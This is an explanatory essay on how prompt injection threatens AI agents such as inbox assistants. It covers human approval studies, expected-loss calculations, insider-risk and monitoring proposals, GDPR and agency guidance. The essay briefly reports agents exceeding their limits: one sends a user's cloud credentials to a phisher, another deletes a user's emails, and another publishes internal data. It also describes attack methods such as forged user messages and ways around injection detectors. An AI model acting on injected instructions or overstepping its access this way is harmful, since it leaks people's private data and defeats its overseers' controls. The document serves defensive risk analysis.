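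In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a developer reports on 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were dangerous, and the players knew to look for them. They missed one in three of the dangerous commands, far fewer than the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed. The comparison is rough because the commands and the people were different, so the rarity of threats may not explain the whole gap.

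The game also shows that human approval depends heavily on whether people understand the request. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that tried to access things like stored credentials. They did worst on a familiar-looking command that ran a hidden script, missing it 64.7% of the time even though the game displayed the script just above the request. Caution also led players to block one routine clean-up command 45% of the time.

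The evidence that repetition itself makes people less attentive is more mixed. People do gradually stop heeding security warnings on their phones. But *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* tracked six new alerts in a system that advises doctors, and responses peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a reminder about flu vaccination. That drop probably occurred because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

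Surveys of people who use agents support Anthropic's general picture. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 33.6% of software practitioners had become less careful about permission requests over time and 20.6% approved them by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. They did this most often for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which is how private data usually leaves.

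Users who know about the risks don't seem to review agents' actions more carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who carefully read the code that agents wrote were hardly more careful about the actions they approved. These results are self-reported and don't show that knowledge makes people careless, but they are a reason to doubt that training users would solve the problem.

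### Asking ordinary users about fewer actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the independent test closest to the inbox assistant. In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and payments. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Every permission request described the action in plain language.

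Yan compared three designs:

| Design | Average requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks the user about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who were asked to approve every action did much better here than Anthropic's testers. They had only 18 requests to read, written in words they understood, and more than a third of the actions were ones they might want to refuse.

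Asking users less often didn't help, however. The model that filtered requests sent all seven unrequested actions to users for approval, along with three legitimate ones, and users approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. If the software had blocked everything the model was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven, but also the three legitimate actions.

The design that let users write their own rules blocked the least. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two intrusive actions without interfering with any of the day's tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. As a group, the 35 reported feeling no less in control than the other groups. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found, in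 a small preliminary study, that people often don't notice when their oversight of an agent slips.

Approving an unrequested action isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, probably because it seemed helpful. The experiment involved no attacks and no real money. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the users' own rules and approving everything was statistically reliable. The results show how readily people agree to plausible extra actions, and a good attacker would disguise a theft as one.

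### When the user is the one deceived

All of this assumes that the user would refuse a harmful action if they noticed it. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the email had already persuaded an employee to help, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the exercise deceived only one employee, these runs measure how reliably Claude complied but don't show how many employees would fall for the email.

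Asking the user for approval would have offered little protection in this case because the attacker had already convinced the user. Having the model follow only the user's instructions wouldn't have helped either, since the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor would also have followed it. Limits on file access and network traffic would have worked because they don't depend on anyone recognizing the attack.

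An approval request warning that Claude was about to send the employee's cloud keys to an outside address might still have made the employee suspicious. But the employee would have had to read it, and a more ambitious attacker could have explained in advance why the step was normal.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian fooled an assistant by forging an earlier message from the user. Asking the user would probably have exposed the forgery at once, since people generally know what they have written. So approval works best when the user knows something that the agent doesn't and that the attacker can't fake.

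### Which of the inbox assistant's actions merit approval

Suppose the inbox assistant asks for approval before every step. An errand that involves finding the accountant's email, opening the tax office's page and sending the reply would need three approvals. Twenty such errands a day would need 60, or about 22,000 a year. If one of those requests comes from an attack, the user has to spot it among all the others, nearly all of them dull searches.

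Now suppose the software asks for approval only when the assistant wants to write to a new address, which happens once a day. The reply to the accountant goes out without a request, and a single attempt to send data to a stranger would be one of 365 requests that year. The user can also judge each request by checking whether they know the recipient and meant to write to them.

Approval therefore suits actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy to understand. This is roughly what users say they want. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of practitioners take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. An inbox assistant might divide its actions like this:

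| Action | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Search and read ordinary mail | Allows it |
| Read password-reset emails and login codes | Refuses |
| Archive a message or move it to the bin | Allows it, with an undo button |
| Reply to someone the user often writes to | Waits briefly so that the user can cancel, then sends |
| Write to a new address | Asks, showing the address and any attachments |
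| Delete mail permanently or forward all of it elsewhere | Refuses, and leaves it to the user |
| Pay a new recipient | Asks, showing the name, account and amount |

Some of this follows Yan's suggestions, which include treating new recipients differently from familiar ones and giving users a short time to cancel reversible actions. Ordinary software has to enforce the list because an agent can lose an instruction that exists only in its prompt, as Summer Yue's agent did.

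The right list depends on who is using the agent. Anthropic thinks developers can often judge a command, but doesn't expect office workers using Cowork to do so. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt Claude more often when it goes off track. This approach may work well for a long programming task, but a leak that takes one second would be over before the user could interrupt.

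The case for asking rarely is plausible but unproven. A person could still miss one attack in 365 requests, and Yan's participants approved many unrequested actions after only a few questions. The last request in the table would soon become routine for someone who pays new suppliers every day. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* notes that people often become used to warnings in familiar payment tasks.

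Even an attentive user may not have the information needed to judge a request for approval. They know whether they meant to pay a builder, but not whether the account number in the builder's email is genuine. Asking for approval can therefore stop a payment they never intended, but to catch a false account number, they would have to phone the builder on a number that didn't come from the email.

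## How security engineers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable

When security engineers can't make a system perfectly secure, they ask whether the remaining risk is worth taking for what the system offers. People treat invoices in much the same way. Most would phone their builder to check a $20,000 invoice before paying it, but few would bother for a $20 one, even though the call takes about five minutes and a criminal could forge either invoice.

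NIST defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk left after security measures. *Appendix C Glossary of Terms*, from a handbook on risk, quotes a definition of acceptable risk as a level of residual risk that someone has determined to be reasonable for a specific IT system. It doesn't specify who decides, or how. ASPR, the emergency preparedness office of the US health department, uses a definition of adequate security that depends on the risk and on how much harm a failure would do. By that definition, the same inbox assistant could be secure enough for a band's fan mail but not for a doctor's correspondence.

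### Locks, safes and cash machines

This way of thinking is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) reported that testers had attacked many general-purpose computer systems and found ways to get unauthorised access to all of them. A designer has to prevent every unauthorised action, and nobody then had a complete method for building a large system without flaws.

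So Saltzer and Schroeder offered design principles instead. The best known is least privilege: every program and every user should have only the privileges necessary for the job. An assistant that summarises today's mail, for example, doesn't need access to the archive or permission to delete anything. The main benefit of least privilege, they wrote, is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It therefore helps even when the designer doesn't know what will go wrong. Four decades later, Levchenko was still teaching their list to computer security students (*Principles*, 2017).

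Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the "work factor", which compares the cost of getting past a defence with the attacker's resources, as makers of safes do. They thought the idea fitted computers imperfectly, because breaking into a computer usually depends on finding a mistake, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take. They had similar doubts about relying on a record of break-ins instead of more elaborate prevention. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, most analysts now accept both ideas.

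In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argued that computers were still easy to attack after thirty years of research because people had suffered little damage and so saw no reason to put up with more security. He didn't think this was foolish. A safe deposit box protects jewellery very well, but it's expensive and inconvenient, so people use one only for things that are valuable and seldom needed. They leave everything else in a house that a burglar could easily enter, and rely on the police to deter burglars.

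Lampson defines the risk of loss as the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by its probability. He presumably means that people should accept a risk when it is less than the cost of protection, since he compares the two in the rest of the argument. He actually writes that they should accept it when it is less than the cost of recovering, but under his definition that is always true.

Sandhu argued in *Good-Enough Security* (2003) that "good enough always beats perfect." His example was the worldwide network of cash machines, where some fraud occurs but at a tolerable level, and customers are comfortable. He doubted that the security engineers of his day could have designed it, because they would still have been arguing about smart cards and buffer overflows. But he also wrote that the hard part is determining what is good enough, that his profession was "completely clueless" about this,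 and that business people and security people didn't understand each other's fields.

How much risk seems acceptable also depends on who bears the losses, as the history of cash machines shows. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security, used the money more effectively, and lost less. Likewise, a company that sells an email assistant may accept a great deal of risk if it bears none of the losses.

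### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

A firm worried about the risk from its inbox assistant has four standard responses. It can avoid the risk by not connecting the assistant to the mailbox. It can reduce the risk by limiting what the assistant can access or do, or by using a model that is harder to fool. It can transfer some of the risk by buying insurance or negotiating a contract that makes the vendor pay for losses. It can accept the risk that remains, ideally after someone with the authority to do so has reviewed it and agreed. Transfer helps with financial losses but does little for privacy, because a client whose diagnosis leaks can be compensated but the diagnosis can't be made private again.

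David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre bases his advice on these responses. He wants the people who own the risk to understand that prompt injection is a residual risk that no product can remove, and to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. He is wary of vendors who claim to "stop" prompt injection, and of filters that block known phrases, which attackers can reword endlessly. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model. A newspaper's mailbox for anonymous sources seems a clear example, because one leak could get a source fired or jailed.

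He also recommends logging enough to detect suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. If the agent reads email, a complete log is a second copy of the mailbox that also needs protection. Logs may also reveal less than engineers hope. Anthropic warns that once a malicious tool result has made an agent leak data, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call". Monitoring is more likely to catch the failed attempts that come before.

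### OpenClaw's three questions

The developers of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, state in its security documentation that there is no "perfectly secure" setup. They ask owners to decide deliberately who can talk to the agent, where it may act, and what it can touch. They advise starting with the smallest access that works and widening it as confidence grows. The model comes last in their priorities because they assume attackers can manipulate it. They want owners to choose settings that keep the damage small when that happens.

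The first question works well for chat. By default, a stranger who messages the agent gets a short code, and the agent ignores them until the owner approves. But with an inbox assistant, everyone who emails the owner gets text to the model. The documentation warns that emails, web pages and attachments can carry an attack even if only the owner can message the agent. So the inbox assistant's safety depends mostly on the answers to the other two questions.

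OpenClaw's default settings are looser than this advice. Commands run directly on the owner's computer without approval, and the sandbox is optional. The developers call this a deliberate choice for a personal assistant with one trusted owner. They usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a boundary such as the sandbox. That fits their threat model, but it leaves the owner to accept a large risk, perhaps without having read the security page.

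The advice to widen an agent's access as confidence grows also has a weakness. Owners mostly gain confidence because nothing has gone wrong, which is the process Rehberger's essay on Challenger warned about.

### The inbox assistant's expected loss

A calculation makes the choices clearer. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a self-employed architect gives an inbox assistant full use of her mailbox, and there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker takes control of it. If that happens, she loses $50,000 through stolen accounts and false invoices to her clients. For a yearly probability *p* and a loss *L*, the expected yearly loss is

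*pL* = 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000.

She could switch to a model that attackers fool half as often. Or she could keep the same model and have software hide password-reset emails and hold any message to a new address for her approval. Suppose these measures cap the damage at $5,000.

| Design | Chance of compromise in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Expected yearly loss once attackers adapt |
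|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted assistant | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Better model | 1% | $50,000 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Limits on actions | 2% | $5,000 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Both | 1% | $5,000 | $50 | $1,000 |

The last column covers the case where attackers find a new method that works on either model and raises the chance of compromise to 20%. The better model would probably keep some of its advantage, but she can't know how much, because measured attack rates apply only to the attacks in the test. With the limits in place, she doesn't need to know, because she would lose at most $5,000 even if an attacker were certain to take control once a year.

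The cap itself might fail, of course. Anthropic's engineers believed that their list of approved addresses would keep files in, and it didn't. If there is a 10% chance that a successful attacker also finds a way round the limits, the expected loss before attackers adapt is

0.02 × (0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $50,000) = $190.

That is nearly twice the $100 in the table but still well below the $500 for the better model. The better model would be the better choice only if the limits failed in more than 44% of compromises. Attackers will also look for gaps in the limits, but as with SQL injection, an engineer can usually close a reported gap in a software rule completely, which retraining a model can't guarantee.

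Caps matter more as agents gain access. Anthropic finds that training has made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing. By May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If the architect used a model that attackers fool half as often but trusted it with accounts that tripled her possible loss, her expected loss would rise from $1,000 (2% of $50,000) to $1,500 (1% of $150,000).

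She should also count what the protection costs. If the assistant writes to one new address a day and she spends ten seconds on each approval, that takes about an hour a year. If her time is worth $100 an hour, the approvals cost about $100 a year, much less than the $900 the limits save.

Real organisations seldom have such numbers. Lampson (2009) complained that they don't know the important parameters, so they can't make good decisions and tend to swing between too much security and too little. They don't measure the time users spend on security either. A calculation like the architect's is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting losses. The limits beat the better model for almost any plausible chance of compromise, so she can choose them even if she doubts the 2% figure.

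### Whether to act on a doubtful request

The same reasoning applies to a single request. In the refund example from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a real approval and a forged one can look identical, so the agent has to risk either accepting a forged approval or refusing a real one. A sensible rule is to act only if the expected harm from the first mistake is less than the expected harm from the second.

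Let *q* be the probability that the request is forged, given everything the agent can see. Let *H* be the harm if the agent acts on a forgery, and *R* the cost of refusing a real request. The agent should act if

*qH* < (1 − *q*)*R*,

which is the same as *q* < *R*/(*R* + *H*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one refund request in a thousand is forged, and that refusing a real one costs $5 because the employee has to send it through the finance system. For a $2,000 refund, paying has an expected cost of $2 and refusing costs about $5, so the agent should pay. For a $50,000 refund, paying has an expected cost of $50, so the agent should refuse.

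The agent could also ask a person to approve the refund. Suppose this takes 50 cents' worth of the person's time, and they miss half of the forgeries, which is roughly how often Yan's participants approved actions they had not requested. Asking about the $2,000 refund then costs $0.50 + 0.5 × $2 = $1.50, which is less than the cost of either acting or refusing. Asking the same person about the $50,000 refund costs $25.50, so the agent should still refuse.

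The rule's weak point is *q*, because attackers who learn that the agent pays $2,000 refunds without asking will send more forged requests of that size. The agent should stop paying automatically once more than about 1 request in 400 is forged, but the company may not notice that the rate has risen that far until it has lost the money. Someone could also send a hundred forged requests that each pass the test. A daily cap on total refunds would limit the loss whatever *q* turns out to be.

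*H* is also hard to quantify when the request is for information. If a stranger claims to be the user's new doctor and asks for an old test result, refusing might cause a day's delay. If the stranger is actually a blackmailer, the harm from sending the result has no obvious numerical value, so the rule's answer depends on the value chosen.

### No worse than a human assistant

People who find such calculations artificial may prefer to compare the agent with a human assistant. Executives have long let assistants read their mail, and those assistants sometimes fall for tricks. If an agent is fooled no more often, it seems unfair to hold it to a higher standard. OpenAI's comparison with a security-aware colleague and Anthropic's with a human contractor both suggest this test.

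Comparing an agent with a human assistant requires a measured error rate for people doing the same job, which published tests of agents rarely include. A human assistant may also be the wrong baseline, because most people who install an inbox agent used to read their own mail. For them, the agent gives strangers another way to reach their private data.

Another difference is that the threat of punishment deters people. Lampson thinks real-world security works mainly because the police catch enough criminals. A human assistant knows that selling a client list could get them fired or sent to prison. Nothing comparable deters a model, and an attacker who emails it from another country runs little risk of being punished.

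The human error rate is weakest as a standard when many people use the same product. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an agent that errs as often as a person could still cause far worse disasters.

### Nadella's insiders

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, used the comparison with employees to argue for less trust in models. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) proposes that companies treat advanced models as they treat powerful insiders. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by acting in potentially harmful ways, and argues that some methods for managing human insiders also apply to AI. Nadella argues that a model need not be malicious to be a risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under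 an attacker's control.

Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports his seven principles:

- No important outcome depends on a single model, and no model checks its own work.
- Every meaningful action leaves tamper-proof evidence that a person can read.
- The company keeps testing the whole system, including against attacks.
- The company decides for itself what a model can access and do.
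- Audits don't depend on the model under review.
- The company assumes that the model is compromised, contains it from the start, and can always stop it mid-task.
- After a failure, the company promptly tells the people affected, and shares what went wrong.

Companies ordinarily do most of this for staff. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions. Like defenders of boundaries, Nadella wants access controls to sit outside the model. He encourages companies to have models test one another, but warns that a model watched by another model can become a set of "nested black boxes". That is a fair criticism of any design that relies mainly on a second model's automatic checks.

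Using two different models helps only in some arrangements. If both must approve a payment, an attacker has to fool both, just as opening a safe deposit box takes two keys. But if each can read the whole mailbox, the attacker needs to fool only one. Lampson made this point about organisations that install several different systems with access to the same data. Requiring both models' approval also protects less than it seems to, because the emails that worked best against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment also fooled other companies' models.

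The emergency stop suits a long task that goes wrong slowly, not a quick leak. A company that assumes its assistant is compromised also has to assume that the attacker can read whatever the assistant can. Controls outside the assistant may keep that information from leaving, but it's hard to find every way the information could get out, as Microsoft's own Copilot has shown.

Nadella's principles also don't determine how much risk is acceptable. A company could follow all seven and still have to decide whether to give the assistant access to its legal correspondence.

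### A worst case the user can afford

Under a stricter standard, the user ignores probabilities and goes ahead only if they could live with the most damage an attack could do (the blast radius). This suits a threat that adapts, because the answer stays the same however good the attackers become. It also avoids a problem with expected loss, which treats a certain loss of $1,000 and a 2% chance of losing $50,000 as equally bad. A large company might agree, but the architect might not if losing $50,000 would close her business.

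Anthropic reasoned partly this way in April 2026, when it judged that the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview was too large for release. But it expected to release similarly capable models more broadly once defenders had strengthened critical systems and safeguards had matured, even though some risk would remain. Anthropic also considers the benefits lost by not deploying a capable agent, so it doesn't treat the worst case as an absolute limit.

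Few people could apply the standard to everything they do. A drive to the shops could kill them, but they drive anyway because that's unlikely. With agents, a low estimate of the probability of harm is much less certain, and attackers can raise the probability. That is a good reason to be stricter with agents, at least about actions that could ruin somebody.

The user also has to know the worst case. The architect can work out how much she could lose under a payment limit, but she can't easily predict what a blackmailer would do with ten years of her messages, and part of the harm would fall on the people who wrote to her. The only dependable way to limit this loss is to keep the agent from accessing the messages.

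### Making attacks unprofitable

Engineers sometimes aim to make an attack cost more than it yields, which is the work factor again. USENIX's *Some facts to keep in mind*, a slide from a 2003 security talk, compares the value of what a defender protects with what an adversary is willing to spend, and attributes breaches to getting this balance wrong.

Making an attack cost more than it earns is a reasonable standard when a thief needs a new attack for every victim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $10,000 to develop an email that takes over an assistant once in every thousand attempts, and that a stolen mailbox is worth $500. Sending the email to one person earns 50 cents on average, so nobody would develop it for a single target. But the thief can send the same email to more people for almost nothing. The attack breaks even at 20,000 recipients and brings in $500,000 at a million.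 So the protection an individual user gets depends on how many other people have the same assistant, and a popular product needs much stronger defences than a rare one.

The standard also assumes that the attacker wants money. A jealous former partner or a foreign intelligence service may spend far more to break into one mailbox than a thief would. The attacker's gain can also differ greatly from the victim's loss. A letter about someone's mental health might sell for a few dollars, but that person might lose their job because of it.

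### Damage that someone can notice and undo

If a person can notice the damage in time and reverse it, even frequent mistakes may be tolerable. An assistant that archives the wrong email does little harm when the user can find it and move it back. Lampson lists recovery, such as restoring from backups, among his defensive strategies. He says it helps a lot with keeping information correct and available but doesn't help with secrecy.

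The harm from a leak depends partly on whether the leaked information can be replaced. Once a user changes a stolen password or a bank cancels a card number, the old one is worthless, so the damage depends on how quickly somebody notices the leak. But nobody can replace a medical history or a private conversation. Other copies may remain after one server's copy is deleted, and people who have read the information may remember it.

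An assistant can therefore meet this standard for the actions it takes and still fail it badly for the data it reads. An undo button lets the user reverse clumsy changes to the mailbox, and a delay before sending lets them cancel a bad reply. Neither helps once a web request has delivered the user's test results to a stranger. For data like that, the engineer has to prevent the leak or deny the agent access.

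Reversing damage also takes staff and time. A bank can refund one customer the same afternoon, but if a million customers report fraud in the same week, most of them will have to wait.

### One flaw in a million inboxes

Suppose a million people use the same assistant under the same conditions as the architect's unrestricted one, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing $50,000. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the compromises are independent, about 20,000 people lose money every year. An insurer could plan for that, and the company would have many cases to learn from.

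At the other extreme, every compromise comes from a single flaw that affects everybody. Each year there is a 98% chance that nothing happens and a 2% chance that a million people lose a total of $50 billion. The expected loss is the same, and so is the risk to each user. But the company would have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without an incident, and might well conclude that its product was safe. Lampson observed that people judge from experience how little security they can get away with, but here they would have no incidents to learn from until the $50 billion loss occurred.

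Real products fall somewhere between the two. Users connect different tools, and an attacker may not reach every user before somebody notices. Still, a user who considers only their own risk leaves out most of the problem. Each of a million people might sensibly accept a small risk to their own mailbox, while the company that serves them all could face a loss too large to repay.

The company can do things about this that its users can't. It can release a new feature to a few thousand people first, limit how many messages all its assistants together send to one new address, and switch off sending everywhere when something looks wrong. Nadella's emergency brake is more useful here than for a single mailbox, because stopping the assistants after a thousand leaks would be too late for the first victims but would keep the other 999,000 users' data private.

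## What data protection law and official guidance require

When the architect worked out her expected loss, she counted only her own money. Her mailbox also holds her clients' addresses, financial details and floor plans. If she works in the European Union, the law also requires her to consider what a leak would do to her clients.

It doesn't require her to make a leak impossible. Article 32 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". What is appropriate depends on:

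- the state of the art;
- what the security measures cost;
- what the organisation does with the data, and why;
- how likely people are to suffer harm, and how severe it would be.

The duty falls on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and on any processor, which handles the data for the controller. The architect is a controller, and the company that hosts her assistant is usually her processor.

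### The Bulgarian tax agency

*A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes the Court of Justice's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) as the first judgment specifically on those requirements. The case arose from a breach of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency that became public in July 2019. Attackers had broken into the agency and published personal data online, affecting more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals would misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her.

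The EU judges held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR "in no way purports to eliminate the risks of personal data breaches". But the burden of proof was on the tax agency, which had to show that its measures were appropriate. The agency also couldn't escape liability just because criminals had done the damage. It would have to show that it was in no way responsible, for example because no failing in its security had caused the harm.

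As with cash machines, the burden of proof affects how careful organisations are. The Court of Justice reasoned that bearing this burden gives controllers a reason to do everything they can to prevent breaches.

### An agent with customer records

Suppose a furniture shop lets an agent answer customers' questions and gives it access to 50,000 customer records. Under the Court's two-stage test, the shop first has to identify what could go wrong, how likely it is and how badly it would hurt people. Anyone can write to the agent, so a stranger could try to make it reveal other customers' names, addresses and orders. A leak would be unpleasant for most customers and dangerous for a few, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner. A leak from a fertility clinic using the same agent would be much worse.

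The shop then has to choose measures that suit those risks. It could require customers to log in, and use ordinary software to give the agent only the record of the customer who is asking. A successful injection would expose almost nothing that the attacker couldn't already see. This design costs little, so a shop that gave the agent all 50,000 records and relied on a filter would have trouble defending its choice.

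A judge would also look beyond the shop's paperwork, because the Court requires national judges to examine what the measures were, how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice. A judge can't automatically treat an expert's report as decisive. Presumably the same is true of a vendor's test in which no attacks succeeded, especially if the attackers couldn't adapt.

### "State of the art" when nobody has a cure

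A shop that loses its records to SQL injection today has almost no excuse, because the fix is cheap and well known. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, so a shop that loses its records that way might argue that it used the best model and filter on the market and that nobody could have done more.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The state of the art includes what engineers know about the limits of their tools, and they have known for years that models and filters sometimes fail. If the shop made a mistake, it was to give a model with a known weakness access to every record when it needed only one at a time. Restricting access is an old technique that works even if prompt injection is never solved. Such restrictions matter more when a weakness is known and unsolved, and the shop can less easily say that the leak was unforeseeable.

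The argument is stronger where restrictions would ruin the service. A law firm might want an agent that reads client files and searches the live web in the same session. Article 32 takes the cost of implementing security into account, but it isn't obvious whether that includes making the agent less useful. The firm could also do without the agent, as it did until recently. But if every known weakness made a product unlawful, the GDPR would come close to requiring that risk be eliminated, which the Court says it doesn't do.

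Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must assess the effects in writing before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. If it can't reduce a high risk, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before starting. So a firm can't decide by itself to accept a serious risk to its clients.

The firm must also keep whatever measures it chooses up to date. A detector that seemed adequate in early 2025 became much harder to justify after Nasr and colleagues showed how to get past most detectors of its kind.

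### The Dutch warning about OpenClaw

In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned of major security risks in AI agents such as OpenClaw and advised against using them with sensitive data. An attacker who controls an agent with access to many apps and sources of information may be able to take over accounts, break into other systems and obtain private data.

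Authorities elsewhere have raised similar concerns. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that China's computer emergency team issued an urgent advisory in March about OpenClaw's weak default settings and extensive permissions. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner has published a statement on the risks, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's notice *Beware of agentic AI security risks*.

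A public warning affects the first stage of the Court's test, because a Dutch company that connected such an agent to its customer records after February 2026 could hardly say it had no reason to expect trouble. The warning is not, however, a ruling that anyone has broken the law.

These agents can also leak data when nobody attacks them. In *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, Olejnik describes an OpenClaw agent with access to a security firm's internal platform. The agent found a relevant analysis there, used it to write an assessment, and published the assessment on a public website, correctly naming the source. It was doing its normal job and treated the internal material like any other information. If the material had included personal data, this could have been a breach under the GDPR, which counts accidental disclosure as a breach as well as theft.

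### ETSI's baseline requirements

The European standards body ETSI has written more specific rules for AI. In December 2025 it turned an earlier specification, TS 104 223, into a European standard, EN 304 223. Companies generally follow such standards voluntarily, unless a contract or a law obliges them to. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers AI systems in general, but several requirements matter a lot for agents:

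- **Permissions.** An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and its developers and operators must assess the risk of granting them.
- **Unsolved threats.** Developers who can't resolve a threat must tell the organisations that run the system, and those organisations must tell their users.
- **Human oversight.** If a company counts on human oversight to reduce a risk, it must design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work.
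- **Logs.** Operators must record what the system and its users do, so that they can investigate incidents.

The second of these applies directly to prompt injection. The vendor of an email assistant can't resolve the threat, so under the standard its users should be told about it, preferably with an explanation of what might happen and what to do. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels partly do this. A company whose only safeguard is an approval button would have difficulty with the third, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

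ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This can't sensibly mean that no attack ever succeeds, because nobody can guarantee that for a general-purpose agent, and ETSI itself acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite all controls.

Operators choose their controls partly by cost and by their "corporate risk tolerance". Relying on the operator's risk tolerance is a looser standard than Article 32 of the GDPR. A furniture shop might tolerate a leak if few customers would complain, but under the GDPR the harm to those customers counts whether or not the shop suffers.

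### Guidance from cyber agencies

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in four other countries published joint guidance with stricter general advice. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. They also advise organisations to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature.

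Read literally, this rules out most inbox assistants, because hardly any mailbox is free of sensitive data. Yet the agencies' example of excessive access, an assistant that can write to any inbox, suggests that they would accept a more limited one. They leave it to each organisation to draw the line:

| Subject | What the agencies recommend | What the organisation has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Only low-risk, non-sensitive ones | Which tasks those are |
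| Access | The minimum that the task requires | How much that is |
| Approval | A person approves high-impact actions, and the agent never decides when approval is necessary | Which actions have a high impact |
| Expansion | More access and independence in stages | When the agent is ready for the next stage |
| Responsibility | A policy that defines legal accountability and who owns the risk | Who that is |

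The agencies suggest requiring approval for network traffic that leaves the organisation, among other things. An agent that browses the web all day could generate hundreds of approval requests, so an organisation that follows the advice needs another way to limit ordinary traffic and can reserve approval for unusual destinations.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the partners, repeated the main points in August. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the centre called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, in line with David C's earlier advice.

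In the United States, the standards institute NIST is still preparing much of its work on agents. In November it released a new draft of its catalogue of attacks, which now focuses on agents, and it is taking comments until December 18 (NIST, 2026). It also plans sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, based on its existing catalogue of controls for information systems. According to Executive Gov, these uses include a workplace assistant that creates calendar entries. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series, covers how organisations identify agents and control what they are authorised to do.

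In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is these agencies' current term for advanced AI.) The ten practices are voluntary and include monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity and coordinating with the people affected. They are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but may also suit those that deploy them. However, the agencies define an incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. This definition excludes theft through prompt injection, though it might cover Summer Yue's deleted emails.

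### The people who wrote the emails

A user can accept a risk to their own secrets, but other people wrote most of what is in an inbox, and usually nobody asked whether they accept the risk too. A friend may have written about a miscarriage, or a colleague about looking for another job.

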